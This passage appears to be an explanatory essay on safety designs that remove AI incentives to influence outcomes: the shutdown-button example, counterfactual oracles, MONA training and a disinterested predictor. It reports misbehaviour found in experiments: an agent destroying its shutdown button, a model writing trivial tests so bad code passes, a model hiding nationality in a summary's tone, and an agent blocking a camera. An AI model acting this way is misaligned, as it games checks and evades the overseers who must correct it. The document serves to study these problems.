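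Taylor gives the example of an agent that gets utility from paperclips if nobody presses its shutdown button and from shutting down promptly if somebody does.

| Action | Is the button pressed? | Utility with the button pressed | Utility with it unpressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | No | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 5 | 0 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 0 | 10 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No | 0 | 9 |

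An ordinary agent destroys the button and gets 9. Under Taylor's rule, no single action is optimal. If the agent shuts down, the button stays unpressed, and given an unpressed button, making 10 paperclips would have been better. If it makes the paperclips, someone presses the button, and given a pressed button, shutting down would have been better. The only optimal policy is to shut down half the time and make 10 paperclips the other half. The button is then pressed half the time, so shutting down and making 10 paperclips are each worth 5, destroying the button is worth 4.5, and pressing it is worth 2.5.

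The agent leaves the button alone, as intended, but its actual utility is always 0, because somebody presses the button whenever it makes paperclips and nobody does whenever it shuts down. A path-specific objective with shutting down as the default would treat the button as unpressed, so the agent would make 10 paperclips and accept being shut down. Its actual utility would still be 0, but its behaviour would at least be predictable.

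A commenter on Taylor's post objected that such an agent also ignores useful warnings. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone will press the button, and the agent sees the coin before it acts. It gets 2 for making a paperclip if the button is then pressed and 1 for making a staple if it isn't. The sensible policy is to follow the coin, which earns 1.5 on average. But under Taylor's rule the agent draws the button's value independently of the coin, so it always makes paperclips and averages only 1. Another commenter thought this behavior was correct, since the coin matters only through the button and the agent is supposed to ignore the button.

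A path-specific objective handles this case better. It compares the action with the default under the same random events, so if the coin has landed heads, the button is pressed under the default too. The agent can therefore respond to signs that someone is about to shut it down without gaining a reason to prevent the shutdown. This works only if the designers' estimate of the default accounts for what the agent has seen.

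### Making the default happen

Instead of estimating what would have happened, designers can arrange for the default to occur some of the time and reward the agent only then. This is how the counterfactual oracle works, the question-answering machine that gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call the random event that hides the answer an erasure. Let *E* stand for an erasure, *I*_E be 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise, *F* be the quantity to predict and *o* the oracle's answer. The reward is

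*R* = *I*_E · *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *S* is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the best answer is the true expected value. One example is −(*F* − *o*)², which penalises the square of the error. Since nobody reads an erased answer, the answer cannot affect *F*:

E[*F* | *E*, *o*] = E[*F* | *E*].

The oracle therefore does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, a prediction of 6 led to an actual profit of 7.8. The network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not, because it was predicting what profits would be if no prediction were published.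 An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would instead have predicted 10.5, the only prediction that would match the resulting profit (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

This design avoids estimating a counterfactual, because the erasures are real. But the oracle learns only from those cases, and someone then has to find the right answer without anyone having read the oracle's. For example, if the question is whether a treatment works, doctors have to test the treatment after an erasure. The scoring system must also be secure against manipulation. Nobody may ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first might then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

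The design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) needs no real erasures, because they occur only in the oracle's planning model. Answers no longer have to be hidden, but the model must again correctly predict what would happen without them. The design is useful for questions about risks, where people want to know what will happen if they do nothing so that they can try to prevent it.

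*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking a predictive AI for the probability of an event on the assumption that its answer has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it immediately. If this assumption contradicts the system's training data, any probability would be as valid as any other. A second copy of the system could check whether revealing the answer would do harm, but the first copy's answer would not take that check into account.

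### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Designers can avoid counterfactuals altogether by giving the agent no credit for later results. This is the approach of *MONA*, the training method that limits an agent's control incentives to the current time step. If *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ the overseer's approval, the agent in state *s* chooses the action *a* that maximises

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*).

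The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. A MONA controller would get credit for the room's current temperature and for the overseer's opinion of its latest action. If a message takes three steps to warm the room, the controller gets no credit for the eventual warmth. It writes to the manager only if the overseer thinks doing so is a good idea.

Researchers at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote tests for a piece of software, then code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could easily pass. The MONA model earned less of the measured reward but wrote better code, as judged by separate, more thorough tests.

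In the second, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then used the summary to decide on the loan. In the artificial data, nationality always matched the correct decision, while cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, by describing the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

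In the third setting, Camera Dropbox, an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a simple board. A camera ends the task when it detects the first box going in. An agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera with one box so that it can score with both. The fully short-sighted MONA agent pushed a single box into the hole, as intended.

These results depend on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, the researchers also tried basing approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. The model again learned to hide the nationality in the summary's tone, although it was still optimising only one step at a time. This happened because the summary could again affect the reward through the later decision, a route that does not exist when an overseer judges only whether a plan looks good.

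MONA also leaves the agent with an incentive to persuade the overseer that an action is good, and it does not address misbehaviour that earns reward within a single step. It may prevent an agent from discovering good strategies that no overseer would have foreseen. The researchers cite a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, whose misbehaviour they thought developers could still detect and correct.

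In practice, overseers will often be trained models, whose forecasts may be wrong. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) began to test the effect of such errors. In the original experiment's published data, a neural network trained in the ordinary way blocked the camera 91.5% of the time, while one trained with MONA and perfect approval never blocked it and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with models trained to approximate it. The best of the resulting agents also never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

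That result is weak evidence about safety, because the agent had barely learned to do anything. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath acknowledges that these were small pilot runs in one environment. A full-length run would show whether an agent that has learned the task also learns to exploit errors in the trained overseer.

### Training that ignores consequences

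*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes that nothing in training should depend on the consequences of a system's outputs. The proposed system learns from a fixed dataset to estimate the probability of statements. Developers never reward it for what happens after someone reads an answer, and never choose between versions of it on that basis. It can still predict how people will react to its answers, but training gives it no reason to prefer one reaction to another.

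Bengio and colleagues argue that training which ignores consequences is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Before an answer is released, a separate safeguard uses the predictor to estimate how likely the answer is to cause harm. To pass this check, a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such predictors are a tiny fraction of those that training could produce, and that training has no direct tendency to find them. From these and other assumptions, they prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces one.

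The condition on choosing between versions may be hard to meet. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, selection between learners was enough to reveal hidden incentives. A company that released several predictors and kept the one with the most satisfied users would select for influence over those users, even if it had trained each predictor only on fixed data.

The argument also requires the training data to separate facts from claims, so that the predictor learns "this person said the drug works" rather than "the drug works". Bengio and colleagues specify what this separation must achieve but give no algorithm for it. Their result doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and it applies only to the predictor. If someone builds an agent that uses the predictor to choose its actions, the agent's own objective determines which outside routes count.
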